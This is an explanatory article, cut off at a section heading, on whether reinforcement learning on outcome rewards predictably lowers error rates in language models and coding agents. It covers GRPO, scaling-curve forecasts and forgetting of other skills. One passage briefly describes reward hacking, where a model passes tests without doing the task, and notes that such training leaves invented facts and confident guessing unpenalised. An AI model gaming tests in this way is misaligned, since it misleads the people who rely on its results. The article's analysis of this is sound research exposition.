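# Do error rates in AI agents and coding models fall predictably with reinforcement learning on outcome signals?

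## How outcome training works and what a predictable fall in errors would mean

Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) trains a language model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Before this stage, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Both earlier stages teach by imitation, whereas outcome RL needs only a way to tell whether a finished attempt succeeded. It therefore suits mathematics and programming, and developers also use it for agents, which are language models that run commands and call tools over many steps.

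*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computing used for reinforcement learning (RL) grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Developers would like to forecast the results of RL before committing that much computing. They can already do so for the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the model's prediction error at that stage falls along a smooth curve as computing grows, so developers can estimate a large model's result before they train it. Wolfe finds the equivalent laws for RL much messier, both in their form and in what they measure. This is partly because of how the training works and partly because people count many different things as errors.

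### One problem, eight attempts

Given a mathematics problem, for example, the model produces several rollouts, which are attempts that run from the first token to the final answer. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. A verifier then scores each one. The verifier may be an answer key, a suite of software tests or another model acting as judge. With an answer key, a right final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

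Researchers most often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to turn these scores into a change in the model. The older standard method trained a second network, typically of comparable size, to estimate an attempt's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. A rollout's advantage is its score minus that average. Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

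If two of eight rollouts are correct, the group average is 2/8, or 0.25. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) dropped this division because it puts extra weight on questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

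Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the two correct solutions also cites a paper that does not exist, the tokens of the invented citation get the same +0.75 as the algebra that led to the answer. A sound step in one of the six failed attempts gets −0.25. Over many problems, much of this cancels out, because a habit that is equally common in right and wrong attempts is reinforced about as much as it is discouraged. Invented citations therefore receive no net penalty unless they spoil the final answer, and if they appear more often in correct attempts, training makes them more common. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which reduces the problem but requires a judge that can grade steps.

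### Why very hard problems teach so little

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability

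p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99^8, or about 0.92. So about 92% of the groups contain no success and give no signal. The formula gives these shares for other cases:

| Success rate on the problem | Silent groups, 8 rollouts each | Silent groups, 64 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
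| 5% | 66.3% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 16.8% | near 0 |
| 50% | 0.8% | near 0 |

Larger groups help, but they require eight times as many rollouts, and no group size helps when the success rate is exactly zero. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore places the useful range of difficulty at success rates between 0.2 and 0.8.

Real problem sets contain many problems outside that range. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often the open model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. With groups of eight, 44% of the groups would be silent. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and on that record, groups for those problems would be silent at any size. These figures describe one fairly small model at a single point, not a training run. A stronger model would have fewer problems it never solves and more that it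 always solves.

*DAPO* (2025), a popular variant of GRPO, samples extra problems and discards those on which all rollouts succeed or all fail. This fills each update with usable comparisons but doesn't help the model learn from the discarded problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that a group of attempts practically never solves, and on its set of hard problems ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of all-wrong groups also performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of that correlation is bound to be circular, since a weaker model fails more problems to begin with.

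The arithmetic suggests that progress will slow, because problems of middling difficulty provide most of the signal and stop providing it as the model masters them. Bay and Yearick simulated training on a set of 6,000 and found that the share of problems that provided no signal rose towards one as training went on. Their simulation reduced each problem to a single adjustable success rate, so learning on one problem could not help with another. In a real language model it can, so the formula cannot predict the error rate at which the slowing ends.

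### Rewards from tests and rewards from people

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function decides the score. The function may compare the final answer with a key or run the model's code against tests. Feedback rewards come from people. Developers may train a reward model to imitate people's preferences between answers, or a product may record whether users accept the model's suggestions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the contrast as a learned judge versus a program. The training algorithm GRPO works with either, and the original GRPO work used a reward model.

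A program that checks answers gives the same result every time and is inexpensive to run, but it checks only what someone wrote it to check. An answer key does not check the reasoning behind the final answer, and a test suite covers only some inputs. People can judge qualities that no program measures, but they are inconsistent and may well approve of something false.

The code editor Cursor uses rewards based on user feedback to train its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the scheme with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. (The figures match the advantages in the GRPO example by coincidence.) If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is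 higher than the reward for showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The production reward is more complicated but follows the same idea.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming comparable traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of unwanted suggestions fell. That is a real improvement for the programmer, but it also shows that a model can lower its error rate by answering less often. Nor does acceptance guarantee correctness, since a user can accept a line with a bug in it. User feedback is also a noisy signal. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply it to Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* and report that the objective is so noisy that progress requires large batches of data.

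### Error rate, pass@1 and pass@k

The error rate is the share of attempts that are wrong by some measure. Every reported rate needs a stated measure because the same answers can have very different error rates depending on whether an error means failing the hidden tests or containing a false statement.

For tasks with a pass-or-fail check, researchers usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The error rate is one minus pass@1. Researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@8 of 7.7%, the complement of the 92% above, and a pass@100 of 63%.

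To estimate pass@k from a limited set of recorded attempts, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends computing the chance that k attempts drawn without replacement from that set all fail, then subtracting it from 1. With two successes among eight rollouts, the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Using the observed 25% success rate directly gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4, or 68%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

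Models with the same average score can differ in how many problems they are able to solve. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.6% of the problems at least once, while the second still solves 50%. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts its coverage. Someone who runs an agent unattended cares mostly about pass@1. Coverage matters for training because GRPO can reinforce a success only after the model has produced one.

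### How small errors add up

An agent's task may take dozens of steps, and one wrong step can make the whole task fail. If a task needs N steps and each goes right with probability p, independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability p^N. A 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 95% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. A tenfold cut in step errors therefore reduces the task failure rate from 39% to 5%.

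Reliability per step also affects how long a task can be before failure becomes more likely than success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that this point comes at 69 steps when reliability is 99% per step, and the same formula gives 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses the encouraging implication that a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a test of short questions can greatly extend the length of task a model completes.

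The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally reliable, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real agents break all three assumptions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early slip in a data task, such as a missing filter or a wrong identifier, carries into later steps, where the agent treats it as correct, until the output is internally consistent but wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which a model's accuracy on later steps fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. It also reports that, across 2,518 recorded runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

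In other cases, the formula is too pessimistic. Agents sometimes recover from errors, and errors may cluster in certain tasks. If half the tasks have perfectly reliable steps and the other half have steps that are 98% reliable, the average step is still 99% reliable, but 68% of fifty-step tasks succeed instead of 61%. So p^N is a baseline and a poor forecast for any particular agent. It does explain why a slow, steady fall in step errors can look like a sudden jump in the number of tasks completed.

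### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who say that errors fall predictably may mean only that more training will lower the error rate by some amount. This is a fair expectation for errors that affect the reward, on tasks like those in training, because each update favours the attempts that scored higher. More training could either raise or lower the rate of errors that don't affect the reward.

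People who call a fall in errors predictable may mean that a curve fits the measurements taken so far, which is easier to achieve than it sounds. Bay and Yearick fitted their theory to a published record of how often a model in DAPO training got a problem right on every attempt, and reached an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. A generic levelling-off curve with one more adjustable number and no theory behind it reached 0.98. Bay and Yearick rightly treat their fit as only a consistency check.

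Or they may mean that a curve fitted to early training forecasts later training. This is the stricter meaning, and the one that matters to anyone paying for a run. In an invented example, the error rate is 40% after one unit of computing, 30% after two and 25% after four. One curve fits these points exactly, halving its distance to an error floor of 20% with each doubling of computing. Another has no floor and falls by about a fifth with each doubling. It misses only the middle point, by 1.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance if the model made one attempt at each of 1,000 problems. Yet at 64 units the curves give error rates of 20% and 10%, and only more training can show which is right. Khatri and colleagues run this kind of test by fitting an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to the early part of a run and comparing it with the rest.

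A forecast also applies to a particular set of tasks, and the choice of set matters as much as the curve. Khatri and colleagues fit their curve to results on 1,000 problems that they drew at random from their training collection and kept out of training. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning that the problems are unseen but of the same kind as those in training. It shows that the model has done more than memorise answers, but not how the model performs on a different kind of task, which they test with a separate competition exam. An in-distribution test often uses the same verifier as training, and therefore has the same mistakes. If the verifier's answer key or tests accept a wrong attempt, that attempt counts as a success in the validation curve.

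Outcome training penalizes some errors more reliably than others. A model usually loses reward for wrong answers in mathematics and code, failed agent tasks, unfixed repository bugs and faulty tool calls, at least when the verifier is sound. It often loses nothing for inventing facts. It also loses nothing for guessing when "I don't know" would have been the honest answer, since a guess can only gain under a plain right-or-wrong score. A model acting as judge may accept an unproved claim that a piece of code is correct, and bad code can pass every test, sometimes because the model has found a way to satisfy the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When errors can escape the penalty in these ways, a falling error rate on the training measure is not evidence that they are becoming less common.

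## Mathematics and code: a forecast tested to 100,000 GPU-hours

Outcome RL penalizes wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems more directly than any other error, so if developers can forecast any error rate, it should be this one. Khatri and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and later presented the work at the ICLR 2026 conference. *How to scale RL*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, called it the first definitive paper on the subject.

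The study produced ScaleRL, a training recipe that combines methods other groups had already published. A recipe is the whole set of choices behind a training run, from the algorithm to the numerical precision. The curve that Khatri and colleagues used to choose the recipe matters more for this question than the recipe itself.

### An S-shaped curve with a floor

One equation describes a training run:

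R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the amount of computing used so far, and R is the share of correct attempts at that point. R0 is the share at the start. A is the share that R approaches with unlimited training, so A − R0 is the total possible gain. Cmid is the amount of computing needed to reach half of that gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In terms of errors, the same equation reads

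error rate = (1 − A) + (A − R0) / (1 + (C/Cmid)^B).

The error floor is 1 − A. Everything after the plus sign is error that training can still remove, and it shrinks towards zero as C grows. With illustrative values of R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61 and B = 2, the curve runs like this:

| Computing | Share of the gain achieved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 70.0% |
| 1 × Cmid | 50% | 54.5% |
| 3 × Cmid | 90% | 42.1% |
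| 10 × Cmid | 99% | 39.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 39.0% |

Increasing computing from three to ten times Cmid lowers the error rate by 2.8 percentage points. Well beyond Cmid, each doubling of computing divides the remaining removable errors by about 2^B, which is four in this example, but by then few are left. The floor is specific to the model, the problem set and the training recipe, and changing any of them can move it.

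### How the study measured and fitted

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems with checkable answers. The model trained repeatedly on all but 1,000 of these problems, so more computing meant more practice on the same material. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 held-out problems 16 times, and its average success rate became one point on the curve.

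The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems. During that pass, the score rises almost in a straight line, and the less stable recipes often stall or fluctuate. To fit the rest of the run, Khatri and colleagues tried values of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of Cmid. They found the best B for every pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

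Researchers who forecast the earlier, text-prediction stage of training usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to measurements from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it gave A = 1.0, which would mean that errors eventually vanish. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead gave 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. The two formulas agree late in training, where the S-curve turns into a power law. But the power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 hours, and by then a forecast can't save much money.

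### What the longest runs tested

In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on the 8-billion-parameter model, then kept training to 100,000. The later measurements followed the extrapolated curve closely. Refitting the curve to the entire run moved A from 0.645 to 0.655, which lowered the estimated error floor from 35.5% to 34.5%. They repeated the test with Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. They fitted that curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 45,000, and the agreement was again close.

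The forecast had to predict less improvement than the figure of 100,000 hours suggests. With the long run's fitted values, Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, the equation implies that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore lower the error rate by at most three percentage points, whatever the starting score. Scout's forecast covered a somewhat larger improvement, from 90% to 98% of the gain, or at most six points.

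In both tests, the runs flattened out at about the level the curve predicted. The power law, fitted to the same data, had predicted that the long run would keep improving towards a perfect score. Neither test shows that a developer can forecast a large fall in errors from the first few per cent of a run.

The shorter forecasts may be more useful in practice. To compare recipes, Khatri and colleagues fitted each variant's curve to its first 8,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 16,000, and these forecasts also held. A team can use such runs to reject a recipe with a high error floor, using about a sixth of the GPU-hours of the longest run. Khatri and colleagues warn in their conference slides that longer training cannot fix such a recipe.

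### Code alongside mathematics

In one experiment, the model trained on mathematics and programming problems together. The programming problems came from the DeepCoder collection, and the verifier ran the model's code against unit tests. Performance on each subject followed its own S-curve, and the extended run continued along both extrapolated curves.

The fitted error floor was 40.5% for mathematics and 38.5% for code, but the problem sets differ in difficulty, so this gap doesn't show that the model is better at code. Training on mathematics alone gave a mathematics floor of 39.0%. That is 1.5 points lower than with code added, a difference within the study's margin of error, so adding code did no clear harm to mathematics.

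The curves differ more in shape than in their floors. B was 2.05 for mathematics but only 1.09 for code. At ten times its own Cmid, the mathematics curve has reached 99% of its total gain and the code curve 92%. Late in training, doubling the compute cuts the removable errors to about a quarter of their previous level in mathematics and to slightly less than half in code. A slower approach also makes a floor harder to estimate, because the run ends further from it. Khatri and colleagues describe their results on mixed training as preliminary, and this one run is thin evidence for code compared with what they gathered for mathematics.

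### What lowers the floor

Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times with identical settings to see how much the fit varies by chance. The values of A varied by at most ±0.015, and they adopted ±0.02 as their margin for judging which differences are real. Three runs are a small sample for setting that margin, but repeating runs of this size takes a lot of compute.

| Run | Error floor | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
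|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 39.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 35.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | 35.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 29.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Joint training, mathematics | 40.5% | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Joint training, code | 38.5% | 1.09 | 1,675 |

The largest drop came from using a bigger model, Scout, which also passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Larger batches and longer attempts each lowered the floor by 3.5 points, but both slowed improvement, raising Cmid more than fourfold.

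A recipe can therefore look worse for a long time and still end up better. Suppose the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 both start with 30% of attempts correct. On the fitted curves, the larger batch is then about 17 percentage points behind at 5,000 GPU-hours and takes the lead only at just under 40,000. A developer who chose between them at 5,000 GPU-hours based on accuracy would choose the smaller batch, which has the higher error floor.

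Numerical precision had a large effect in one recipe. RL systems often use one program to generate attempts and another to train on them, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training update depends on the ratio between such probabilities, so small mismatches distort it. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers in both programs, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61, lowering the error floor from 48% to 39% on the same model and problems.

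The loss function, which turns rewards into changes in the model, also affected the ceiling. The attempts in a batch come from a slightly older copy of the model, so training weights each token by how much its probability has changed since. Under DAPO's loss, a token stops contributing once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. CISPO, the loss used in ScaleRL, caps the weight but keeps the token. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO raised the ceiling by a large margin. The ceiling also depended on the exact cut-off in DAPO's loss, whereas CISPO gave much the same result across the range of caps that Khatri and colleagues tried.

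Other choices mainly changed how quickly the error rate fell. Using different ways to average the loss or normalize the advantages barely changed the error floor, nor did penalizing long answers instead of forcing them to stop. PipelineRL, in which the model keeps generating attempts during training, mostly reduced processor idle time.

The distinction between choices that change the ceiling and choices that change only speed is not sharp, and the paper is not fully consistent about it. Its introduction says the selection of training problems changes only speed, yet an early experiment found that permanently dropping problems with a success rate of 90% or more also raised the ceiling. An appendix also attributes a higher ceiling to PipelineRL. The results also depend on what else is in the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished ScaleRL, every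 variant reached a ceiling within the ±0.02 margin, including the one without the precision fix that had added nine points in a weaker recipe. Several components seem to protect against some of the same problems, so removing one does little while the others remain. On Scout, however, the precision fix still helped.

### Runs that leave the curve

Several runs collapsed, which the S-curve cannot represent because it only rises. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after 6,000.

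They trace many of these failures to truncation, which happens when the model's reasoning hits the length limit before it gives an answer. At their standard batch size, runs usually became unstable once 10% to 15% of attempts were truncated, and they did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL on the smaller model kept truncations below 5% for more than 90% of training, and Scout stayed below 2%. Separately, runs using GSPO, a rival loss function that scored nearly as well as CISPO, sometimes diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued these runs on the smaller model but not on Scout.

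The claim of predictability therefore holds only for a stable recipe, and a good fit to the early part of a run doesn't guarantee stability later. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the truncation rate as a warning sign. A long run needs that kind of check as well as the fitted curve.

### A law without a floor

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a simpler law. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family with GRPO at seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They ran each configuration three times and measured the error rate on 500 held-out problems. Their formula is

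log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N).

L is the error rate, N is the number of parameters, and X is either the computing or the amount of training data. E(N) sets the height of the line. The slope k(N), which they call learning efficiency, sets how fast errors fall: each tenfold increase in X multiplies the error rate by 10^−k. Larger models have steeper slopes, up to a limit:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

For models without instruction tuning, one of the fits gives Kmax = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion parameters. With these values, ten times as much compute cuts the error rate by about 10% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for a 32-billion one and 23% for a 72-billion one. For a model of unlimited size, the cut would be 27%. These cuts are relative, so a 23% cut lowers an error rate of 50% to about 38%. Halving the 72-billion model's error rate would take more than 400 times as much compute.

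Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the early steps of a run to predict the rest, and to models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently the 72-billion model would learn. Both forecasts closely matched the measurements. The fit to the smaller models implies a slope of 0.122 for the 72-billion model, compared with 0.114 from the fit to early training steps. The ScaleRL study makes no forecast across model sizes, because it fits each model separately. Tan and colleagues' forecast across sizes is only partial, however, because the formula gives the slope for a new model size but has no equation for E(N), the height of the line.

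Tan and colleagues have little evidence from the largest models that k levels off, since they had only one model above 32 billion parameters and say that they could not check the trend beyond it. With equal computing, the 32-billion model at first beat the 72-billion one, because its training steps each require less. The formula also fitted models from the Llama 3 family, but with a different Kmax (0.089), so a developer would have to refit its constants for a new family.

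A straight line on logarithmic axes has no floor, which puts this law at odds with ScaleRL's. Khatri and colleagues' experiment with the power law helps to decide between them. When that fit gave A = 1.0, the equation reduced to error rate = D/C^B, which is exactly the form of Tan and colleagues' law, and the run levelled off instead of following it. The models and recipes differ, so this doesn't prove that the Qwen2.5 runs would level off too. But Tan and colleagues themselves associate the constant slope with the period of rapid improvement, and their appendix offers an alternative with a floor:

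L = L∞ + (N0/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D0(N))^β)

Here D is the amount of training data, and the fraction has the same form as the removable errors in the ScaleRL equation. But Tan and colleagues split the floor into L∞, which remains at any model size, and a part that shrinks as models grow. When fitted to the first 30% of each run, this curve also matched the rest. To extend it to the 72-billion-parameter model, they had to set λ and D0 specifically for that model.

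The two laws are easiest to reconcile if the straight line is the middle stretch of an S-curve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (both 2026) treat a related straight-line law similarly, using it for runs that end before saturation. The practical risk for a developer is extending the line too far, since it implies further gains at every budget.

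### How many attempts per problem are worth buying

In both laws, computing is a single quantity, but a developer has to decide how to divide it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026) studied that decision with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It measures the computing budget in total rollouts, which is the number of problems in each update times the rollouts per problem times the number of updates. With a million rollouts and 32 problems per update, a developer can run about 3,900 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, or 61 at 512.

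With few rollouts per problem, the model improved quickly and then stalled, while with many it improved slowly at first but kept improving for longer. The best number of rollouts per problem therefore rose with the budget before levelling off. On problems that the main model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and larger groups of up to 2,048 rollouts gave no further improvement. On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most about 6% of the time, the limit was lower, and groups of 512 gave a worse final result.

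Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups helped the model solve more of the hard problems at least once, as one would expect, since a rare success is more likely to turn up among many attempts. But large groups also use many rollouts on problems that the model still never solves. More frequent updates on the problems it could solve did more to raise the average success rate. On the easier set, larger groups mainly made the model more consistent, raising the share of problems that it solved in all four attempts.

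Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered. However, they compared only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total batch fixed, so more attempts meant fewer problems. They thought clearer differences might appear with much larger batches. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that an error floor measured with few attempts per problem may not be the lowest the model can reach.

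Cheng and colleagues also found that some problems got worse while the average improved. Even on the easier set, some problems that the model had solved 30% to 60% of the time ended training with a success rate near zero. They attribute this to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem hurts performance on another. Larger groups spread the gains more evenly. The average error rate can therefore fall smoothly while the model gets worse at some problems, and a forecast of the average doesn't identify which ones.

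The number of training problems also limits improvement. Performance kept improving up to groups of 512 with 6,000 training problems, but with only 500 problems, groups of that size led to overfitting and worse results on held-out problems. Tan and colleagues could repeat a smaller set 25 times without clear damage, but saw overfitting at 100 repetitions. Khatri and colleagues also trained by repeating a fixed collection, so some of their error floor may come from the collection rather than the model, but their experiments don't separate the two.

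### What the forecasts cover

Khatri and colleagues forecast performance only on in-distribution problems, as researchers studying the earlier stage of training do, because results on outside tests may be a poor basis for fitting curves. Scores on outside tests, including the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, generally rose along with the validation results.

In runs with small batches, however, scores on outside tests stopped improving early, even as the error rate on problems held out from training continued to fall. The validation curve alone would not have revealed the problem. Larger batches avoided this stagnation, which is a reason to prefer them in addition to their lower error floor.

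Khatri and colleagues leave a full account of generalization to others and list multi-turn training, agentic interaction and long-form reasoning as future work, so their evidence covers single answers that a program can check. Extending it calls for some caution, because *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which used the game environment Craftax, argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments.

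## Forecasts outside the training tasks, and problems that more training does not reach

Khatri and colleagues' forecasts held on problems like those the model had trained on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an October 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley, tested forecasts on other kinds of tasks. It also found that coverage sometimes fell while the average score rose, a pattern researchers have argued about since 2025.

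### Forecasting to twice the computing

The Berkeley researchers used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems. A second Qwen run added 5,000 programming problems. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so a run included about 1.6 million attempts. A mathematics attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct, and a program's reward was the fraction of ten tests it passed.

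They made forecasts for the two Qwen runs on five tests. Three cover mathematics (MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions), one covers programming (LiveCodeBench), and one covers reasoning about plans (ACPBench). They fitted curves to the scores up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350. This took nearly twice the computing because the models' answers grew longer during training.

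One of the two curves was the S-curve (sigmoid) from the ScaleRL study. The other was the log-linear law:

R = R0 + b · log(C/Cref)

R is the score, R0 is the base model's score, and C is the computing used so far. Cref is the amount of computing at which the line starts to rise above R0, and b is the slope. Each doubling of computing adds about 0.69 × b points. The fitted slope for the mathematics run on AIME 2024 was 5.66 points, or 3.9 points per doubling.

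This law cannot hold indefinitely, because its line keeps rising and a score cannot exceed 100%. The mathematics run had reached 87.4% on MATH500 by step 200, and its fitted line gains 1.9 points per doubling of compute, so it would pass 100% within seven more doublings, at roughly 100 times the compute. Tan and colleagues' straight line avoids this problem because it describes the logarithm of the error rate, so the predicted error rate approaches zero without reaching it.

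Like that line, the log-linear law can still work for a while as an approximation to the middle of an S-curve. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the S-curve's slope is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of the total gain achieved so far. The slope peaks at the halfway point and falls to 36% of its peak once the model has made 90% of the gain. A training run that ends before then shows little sign that the curve is flattening.

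Both laws fitted the data up to step 200 well, with R² between about 0.85 and 0.99 on the individual tests. For AIME 2024, the study's fitted constants (with computing measured in training steps) give these scores:

| Qwen run | Curve | Step 200 | Step 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | S-curve | 33.7% | 36.0% |
| Mathematics | Log-linear | 33.8% | 38.2% |
| Mathematics and code | S-curve | 44.7% | 45.5% |
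| Mathematics and code | Log-linear | 47.3% | 54.9% |

Scores in the mathematics run kept rising after step 200 and stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. Scores in the run with added code levelled off, and the S-curve predicted the later ones better on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, while the log-linear forecasts were increasingly too high.

The Berkeley researchers conclude that forecasts up to twice the amount of computing were reliable for mathematics and for the average of the five tests, but less so for coding and planning. However, a developer at step 200 would still have had to choose between the curves, and the quality of the fit was a poor guide to which would forecast better. On ACPBench, the log-linear law fitted the run with code slightly better (an R² of 0.934 against 0.926), but the S-curve forecast the results better.

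The fitted error floors were even less certain. For the run with code, the S-curve puts the LiveCodeBench floor at 51.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and at 62% if it is measured in training steps. For the mathematics run, the curve fitted to the same test has a floor of zero and puts the midpoint of the improvement beyond a million GPU-hours, although the fit used only a few thousand. Khatri and colleagues could estimate a floor because their runs lasted long enough to approach one.

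Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that a commercial model's pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data both grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. It also reports that accuracy rose smoothly on held-out tasks, and Meta concludes that the gains "predictably generalize". Meta is reporting on its own product, and it describes the shape of curves it had already measured, which is weaker evidence than a forecast checked against later training.

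### What mathematics training did to other skills

Scores on all five tests in the forecasting experiment improved during training. The Berkeley researchers also tested the models on a wider range of tasks, and many of those scores fell. The table shows some of the results before and after 200 steps of mathematics training.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
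| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ToolUse (correct tool calls) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8% | 29.1% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
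| WildGuardTest (appropriate refusals) | 74.0% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 75.9% |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the tests, one model improved and the other got worse, although both had trained on the same problems. So a developer cannot use one model's results to predict even whether another model will improve or get worse on a test.

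Both models got worse on IFEval, HaluEval and two tests of how they respond to harmful requests, though Gemma lost only one or two points. The mathematics reward measured none of these skills. Adding programming problems to the Qwen run raised its coding scores but lowered its IFEval score further, to 56.7%.

One ToolUse question asked for five facts about the physical characteristics of axolotls. The base Qwen model made one correct tool call and stopped. After training, it made the same call, then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the call, so the test marked the answer wrong. The trained model could still make the correct call but no longer ended its answer at the right point.

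Imitation training on mathematics caused more forgetting than RL did in this comparison. When the Berkeley researchers fine-tuned the same two models on 40,000 worked solutions, Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tests and Qwen on ten. Gemma's LiveCodeBench score fell from 30.5% to 8.9%. RL still caused some forgetting, which was not visible in the rising mathematics curve.

### Fewer errors but fewer solvable problems

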